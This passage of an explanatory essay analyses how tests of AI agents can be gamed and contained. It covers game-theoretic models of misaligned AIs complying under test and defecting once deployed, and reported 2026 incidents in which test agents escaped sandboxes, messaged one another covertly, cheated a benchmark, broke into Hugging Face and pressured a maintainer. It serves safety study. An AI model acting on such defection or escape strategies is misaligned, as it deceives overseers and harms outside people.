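The zero follows from reasoning backwards. If the number of tests has an upper limit, any task beyond that limit must be real, so a misaligned AI defects there. A company that reaches the limit has seen only good behaviour, which aligned and misaligned AIs would both have shown, so it has learned nothing about which kind it has. If deploying without testing wasn't worthwhile at the start, deploying still isn't, so the company won't. The AI anticipates this, so the same argument applies to the task before, and so on back to the first. Chen and colleagues argue that the difficulty remains even without an upper limit.

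They also think the promise needed in the lower row is much harder to believe. If the AI can't remember, the company only has to refuse to deploy an AI that failed, even though deploying it would be profitable. If the AI remembers, the company has to release it on the appointed day, knowing that a misaligned one will defect. The company can get near-perfect behaviour in all four cases from a misaligned AI that would rather comply than stay unused.

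### Paying to simulate someone else's agent

Sometimes the party that wants to test an agent doesn't own it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. If Alice declines the offer, neither gains anything. She declines because Bobble would gain more by cheating her than by cooperating.

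Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. It isn't stable for Alice to always check and Bobble to always cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the test to save the $7,000, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. In a stable outcome, each makes the other indifferent between two options.

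Let *x* be the probability that Bobble defects and *y* the probability that Alice simulates. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25(1 − *x*) − 100*x* from trusting Bobble without simulating and 25(1 − *x*) − 7 from simulating first. These are equal when *x* is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates, and expects 150(1 − *y*) from defecting, because Alice loses her money only if she didn't simulate. These are equal when *y* is five sixths. At these probabilities, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, so both are better off than if simulation were unavailable. It also remains possible that Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away without simulating, as she would if simulation were unavailable.

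Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper, because her rate depends only on what Bobble stands to gain. If a simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. Above $20,000, simulating is no longer worthwhile and the cooperative outcome disappears.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated party is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation makes an outcome possible that is better for both sides. In other games, it can harm both. In one of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, after which the second partner protects the profit with a secret four-letter password. The first could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. If the first partner can cheaply simulate the second's choice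 of password, the first can steal the money without that risk. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. Something similar could happen if a client could run a copy of a coding agent together with its stored access keys.

Simulation can also hurt only the player that does it, even when it is free and voluntary. In one game, the simulating player would normally receive 2. If the other player expects to be simulated, it can choose an action that benefits itself more, and the simulating player's best response then earns only 1. But in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the side that does it.

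### Agents that act at random

Alice learned exactly what Bobble's AI would do, but running a copy of a language model shows only how often it takes an action, because the original will draw its own tokens at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) find in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this weaker kind of simulation can be worthless.

In their version, Alice may lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If it cooperates, Alice and Bob make $20,000 each, and if it defects, Bob keeps the loan. For $2,000, Alice can first simulate the robot to learn *k*, its probability of cooperating. If she pays, she then lends if her expected profit before the fee, 20*k* − 100(1 − *k*) in thousands of dollars, is at least zero, so *k* must be at least five sixths, or about 83%. Bob has no reason to send a more honest robot. But at 83% Alice earns nothing on average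 and can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to send an honest robot, and Alice doesn't make the loan.

Alice is better off if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can limit the possible theft to $25,000 by accepting a profit of only $10,000 for each side, and the robot can't tell which choice she has made. A robot that cooperates 83% of the time would then get only partial trust. Full trust requires

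20*k* − 100(1 − *k*) ≥ 10*k* − 25(1 − *k*)

so *k* must be at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually sends an 88% robot, which earns Alice about $5,900 on average and more than covers the cost of simulation. He sends one that always defects about 8% of the time, and Alice sometimes skips the simulation and trusts partially. Both come out ahead. A client could get the same kind of protection by giving a new coding agent access to one unimportant repository.

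This weaker simulation generally can't help if the simulated agent can see the other party's move before acting, as the robot could before Alice had the option of partial trust. It can help when the parties also need to coordinate. It is sometimes better for both sides than exact prediction, because if a robot picks its password at random, knowing its probabilities doesn't reveal the password. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation would improve an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large games.

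### Solving larger games by computer

A real testing programme has several kinds of test and many rounds of use, so its games are too large to solve by hand. Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark of 61 decision problems with imperfect recall, and one of its three families consists of AI agents in simulated tests. In their simplest example, the tester runs a test with probability four fifths and, if the agent complies, may run a second with the same probability. A deployed agent receives 10 for defecting and 1 for complying. If it complies with probability *c*, its expected payoff is

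(0.2 + 0.16*c* + 0.64*c*²) × (10 − 9*c*)

The first factor is the probability of reaching deployment after zero, one or two tests. The payoff peaks at about 2.43 when the agent complies roughly 55% of the time. A misaligned agent therefore behaves well about half the time even when it faces at most two tests.

This small game also shows why larger ones are hard to solve. An agent that always defects earns 2 and would earn less if it complied slightly more often, so a program that improves the strategy in small steps could stop there and miss the better one. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general, so Tewolde and colleagues mostly look for strategies that no small change would improve.

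In the larger problems, an agent can behave differently in different scenarios. A self-driving car might be tested in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. A misaligned agent might comply in one scenario so that it keeps the chance to defect in another where the reward is greater, so good behaviour in the city would be weak evidence of good behaviour on the motorway.

Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, solved the simulation problems only up to about 100,000 nodes (possible points in a game). A faster method, regret matching, repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. One version found a solution to a problem with about four million nodes in seven minutes, while the usual step-by-step method took 45 minutes to reach the same payoff. The company could use such programs to see how a hostile agent would respond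 to different test plans before running any of them. But the benchmark tests only the algorithms, using invented payoffs for the agents and no real AI system.

### How far the assumptions hold

Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying a model's conclusions to reality when its assumptions don't hold there. For example, the formula for an AI that never recognises tests suggests that the company could make the expected harm as small as it likes by running enough tests. This is false if the AI can pretend to be safe or wait for proof that it is in the real world.

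The assumption that runs share no memory is a strong one for a coding agent. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a player gains from perfect recall and shows that the gain has no general upper limit. In the example with 1,000 tests and *u* at 0, a forgetful assistant expects about 3.7 successful defections, while one that could count its earlier runs would know when the tests were over and could expect 10,000. The assistant would therefore have a very strong reason to leave notes for later copies.

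The company's agent keeps notes as part of its job, and once the agent is in use, its notes will soon go beyond anything in the tests. The company could erase the new notes before every task, but the agent would then lose everything it had learned about the company's code. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running and resetting an AI may be unethical if it has interests that matter morally.

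Another assumption in the models is that the deployed system follows the policy it had in the tests. A company that tests its own agent can freeze it, but a client who tests someone else's agent may receive fake code, or code that the owner later changes. To calculate its best strategy, an agent also has to know the number of tests and the rule for passing them. An agent that overestimates the number of tests will defect less often than is best for it, and one that underestimates the number is easier to catch.

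A language model could plausibly defect in about one of every 1,001 tasks without any randomness, by defecting only on a kind of request that makes up about a thousandth of its work. It would be even less likely to be caught if it chose a kind of request that seldom appears in tests.

Another assumption is that a rejected AI gets nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI may be less disciplined if it expects the company to replace it with another that has similar aims. This could easily happen in the example, because the company's supplier would probably train the next agent in much the same way. An agent that cares about results in the world, whichever system brings them about, would then lose little by failing the test.

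In the models, a test costs nothing and can do no harm, and the AI cares only about deployment. After the incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises, no company can assume that tests are harmless. If a defection in a test can cause real damage, each additional test carries a risk, so more tests are not always better. The example is too pessimistic in another respect, because it lets the assistant defect 10,000 times without anyone stepping in. If the company monitored real use and withdrew the assistant after the first visible defection, even an assistant that recognised every test could defect openly only once. Withdrawing it would protect the company well against deleted tests, but much less against an act that can't be undone.

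The assumption that evaluators see every defection is most plausible for work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, and suggest that the most valuable tasks, which need long planning, may also be the hardest to check and simulate. These methods are therefore likely to be least reliable for the work a company most wants to delegate.

Some researchers go further and think testing will stop working altogether for systems far more capable than people, so improving it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík, the first author of the 2025 paper, partly sympathizes with this view, but he and his co-authors reply that the evidence is far from conclusive. More capable AI will help testers build better simulations, but it will also help the tested system recognize them. Nobody yet knows whether the simulations or the system's ability to recognize them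 will improve faster.

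## Keeping the test from reaching the real world

Besides the four premises, a test needs containment, so that the copy can't damage anything real. Containment often conflicts with realism, as it did with the access keys in the company's test, because the live connections that make a simulation convincing also let the copy act on the real world.

In *n* runs, the expected number that do real harm is

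*n* × *b* × *a*

where *b* is the probability that a run has a usable path to the outside, and *a* is the probability that the copy then does harm through it. Suppose a configuration error leaves 1% of 3,000 runs connected, and the copy misuses the connection one time in ten. The company should then expect three harmful runs. It can reduce *b* by isolating the copy, although a capable copy may increase *b* again by finding a flaw in the isolation. The company doesn't know *a*, because finding out how the agent behaves is the purpose of the test. It therefore has to isolate the copy well enough for an agent much worse than the one it hopes it has.

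A test needs other safeguards besides isolation. Singh and colleagues describe a sandboxed experiment by separately listing its boundary, the monitors that record what the tested system does, the interventions that can stop it, and the remaining risk. In their example, a warehouse robot works inside a guarded cell on a separate network. Sensors record the force of its contact with objects, and a relay stops the robot if the force exceeds a set limit. They list contact with people as a remaining risk because the cell doesn't represent it. For the coding agent, the boundary might be a closed network, the monitor a program that reads commands as the copy issues them, and the intervention an automatic stop.

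Containment also keeps the test results valid. A copy that escapes the sandbox may find the answers to its tasks or leave notes for later copies, and the tests then no longer measure what the testers intended.

### Worlds with no way out

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested studying AI systems more intelligent than humans by first creating them in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without directly affecting ours. Observers could watch a system in many environments and give it access to our world only if it seemed benign. Ideally, the laws of the simulated world would ensure that nothing done inside could cause a leak. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity". The "singularity" is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that might begin once AI systems design better AI systems.

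Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that had no effect on us would be useless to us, and as soon as we observe the simulation, information leaves it and affects us. People also decide whether to let the system out, and it could try to persuade them. If it could talk to them, it might tell them about the diseases it would cure if they released it. Even without a conversation, a system that had read human texts could work out how its observers think, then behave in whatever way would persuade them to release it.

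A leakproof world would therefore also have to keep information from getting in. Its designers would tell the system nothing about us and avoid any quirk that might reveal that its world was designed. Chalmers thought that a system vastly more intelligent than people would almost certainly get out anyway, but that these precautions could give people time to study earlier, weaker systems. If one of those systems turned out badly, he preferred slowing its simulation to switching it off, because he considered switching off a world of conscious beings a form of genocide.

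The coding agent's company can't avoid the leak that Chalmers described, because it learns nothing from a test unless somebody reads the transcript. The first reader is often a language model that grades the transcript, and the copy's text could conceivably influence the grade.

In a chapter on testing AI in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) asks whether the tested agent will act in the real world. One of his examples of a future AI is a company's server that talks with all the company's customers and learns how they influence one another, in more detail than any person could understand. Such a system might well influence the people who watched it during a test.

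Several precautions would reduce this risk. Designers can define the agent's aims entirely in terms of the simulated world, so that it gains nothing by changing anything outside. They can finish the run before anyone looks at it, so that the agent can't adjust its behaviour to the observers' reactions. They can also make sure that nobody who reads the results can release the agent without someone else's help, in case the agent tempts them with offers. Only the last precaution is easy for the company in the example. Its agent's aims came from training, and nobody can simply rewrite them. If people can't look until the run is over, a program has to monitor it and stop it when necessary.

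Jacob Cannell's later *simbox* proposal would keep out all knowledge of our world. Developers would raise AI systems from the start in a sealed simulation and test them there, so the systems wouldn't know that there were people outside to persuade or computers to break into. They would also have little reason to suspect a test, so the proposal addresses evaluation awareness as well as containment.

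This can work only for systems trained entirely inside the simulation. The coding agent learned from human writing, and its weights already contain a lot of knowledge about software, companies and AI testing. If the company could remove that knowledge, the result would be a different agent, and the first premise would fail.

Even for a system raised in a simbox, good behaviour there may not carry over to our world. Suppose a system shares its food fairly in a simulated village. Its developers still don't know what it would do with a company's access keys. Before it could do useful work for the company, it would have to learn about our world, and this might make it behave differently from the system they tested. Honesty and concern for others may be general enough to survive the move, as a defender of the proposal could argue, but developers could check this only by testing the system again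 after it had learned about us, when the simbox would no longer protect them.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 three organisations found that AI agents under test had acted on other people's computers. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, described earlier, a misconfiguration had given the agents internet access. Britain's AISI had allowed access deliberately. OpenAI had blocked it, but its agents found a way around the restrictions.

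In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) describes the test environment as highly isolated. The agents could reach one service outside their sandboxes, an internal store of software packages, because they needed to install software. Their task was to find security flaws, and they found a previously unknown one in this store and used it to reach the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the set's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but those that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in the package store, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models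 and data, might hold the answers. From 11 July, agents broke into its systems and obtained some private data.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by then by cheating. They continued because they had read about the benchmark online and believed the grader would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

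OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents messaging each other and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who responded to an outage of the package store in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They repaired the store and the tests resumed. The repair closed particular holes, but the agents were still inclined to look for new ones, and by 8 July they had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

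### What the models believed

For most of each run, Anthropic's models trusted the instructions that described a simulation and mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The models differed in how they responded to evidence that these systems were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against the real company that had the same name as an invented firm. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real and continued. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

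Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. When automatic scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

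An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it worked out that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped. Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models acted on false information from their testers. That description fits the research model's run, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since Opus 4.7 attacked a company after recognising that it was real. Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 was wrong to go to such lengths to publish its package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

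The agents' recorded reasoning shows that some knew they were attacking an outside company, probably without permission, so a mistaken belief about the setting can't explain the attack on Hugging Face. One agent hesitated for this reason, then resumed after another sent it a message to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI lists the agents' readiness to adopt other agents' goals as one of the causes of the incident. This readiness also makes the worry about graders more plausible, because it shows that text written by one model can change what another is willing to do.

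In Anthropic's exercises, models that wrongly believed they were in a simulation did things that at least one of them had called unacceptable in the real world. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. If the coding agent's company tells the copy that a session is a test, as in the comparison suggested earlier, and the session turns out to have a live connection, the copy may have less reason to be careful with it.

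### Safeguards that testers switch off

All of these tests ran without the protections the models have in ordinary use. Testers remove them to measure the most a model can do, because they learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses the task. Removing the protections greatly increases *a*. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did.

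A company that wants to know how its agent will behave at work should test the copy with every instruction, filter and approval step that the original will have. This makes the test safer and also more realistic, because the original won't act without those protections. Realism and safety conflict again if the company also wants to know what the agent would do if the protections failed. That test needs much stronger isolation than the ordinary one.

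### One test with the real internet and one without

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge in which testers deliberately gave AI models internet access. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It allowed the access so that the models could download tools, and to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

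The agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox therefore protected AISI, as intended, but it gave no protection to anyone on the internet.

Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12. Anthropic found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of internet access, because the models and tasks differed and many of Anthropic's runs were presumably sealed as intended. Still, the rates suggest that testers rely heavily on the boundary when the agents are capable and the tasks are hard.

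The July runs also can't show how often these models would misbehave elsewhere. The problem arose in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions given to the agent led it to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. That error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went beyond it.

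AISI's exercises for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, only made it look as if someone had left internet access on. Researchers could run them about a thousand times, half with clearer instructions, because the targets were fake. With live access, the same comparison would have included about 60 runs in which the model attacked real targets.

The clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's attacks. They would probably have helped in July too, when AISI had not told the agents to leave the open internet or real people alone, but they wouldn't have made live access safe. Even with the clearer instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of every 500 runs. At that rate, an agent would have about a 39% chance of attacking at least once in 122 runs.

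The live runs provided evidence about other people. AISI learned that a real maintainer refused the code, whereas a simulated maintainer's response would have depended on how a language model played the part. But the real maintainer had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and an evaluator could study the same question with volunteers.

Live access in July also did not settle whether the agents believed their actions were real. AISI says its analysis gives a mixed picture of when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world and how far they thought they were in a fictional test. The simulated exercises leave the same doubt, because Astra may have attacked more freely if it thought the targets were invented, or held back if it suspected that someone was watching for attacks. The July runs therefore exposed real people to risk without removing the main uncertainty about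 simulated runs.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the time of its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped. It is expanding its monitoring and demanding more assurance from outside firms that build tests for it. It also thinks telling the models which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents.

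AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, but some of the behaviour was already three days old. The team detected the traffic through general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. The institute is now adding monitors that can block an action during a run, finer limits on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It will no longer grant internet access by default, and anyone who wants it for a test will have to justify it.

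OpenAI is separating its sandboxes more strictly, so that a break-in at one service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. It already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring depends on models continuing to write revealing reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that Astra does so less than its predecessor.

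OpenAI is also trying to reduce *a* through training, by rewarding models that report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish it. This should also help in deployment, where a coding agent will meet impossible requests. But a tester can't rely on it for containment, because the training may have failed on the agent being tested.

For the coding agent's company, live access would be hard to justify. Its engineers can fill the sealed container with the packages the old agent used, give the copy access keys that work only on imitation services, and have a separate program try to escape the container before the copy runs. If a request fails because a package is missing, the engineers can add it and repeat the run. They will lose some realism and time. They should also include a few requests that can't be completed, give the copy a clear way to give up, and watch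 those runs most closely, since hard or apparently impossible tasks preceded much of the trouble at OpenAI and AISI.
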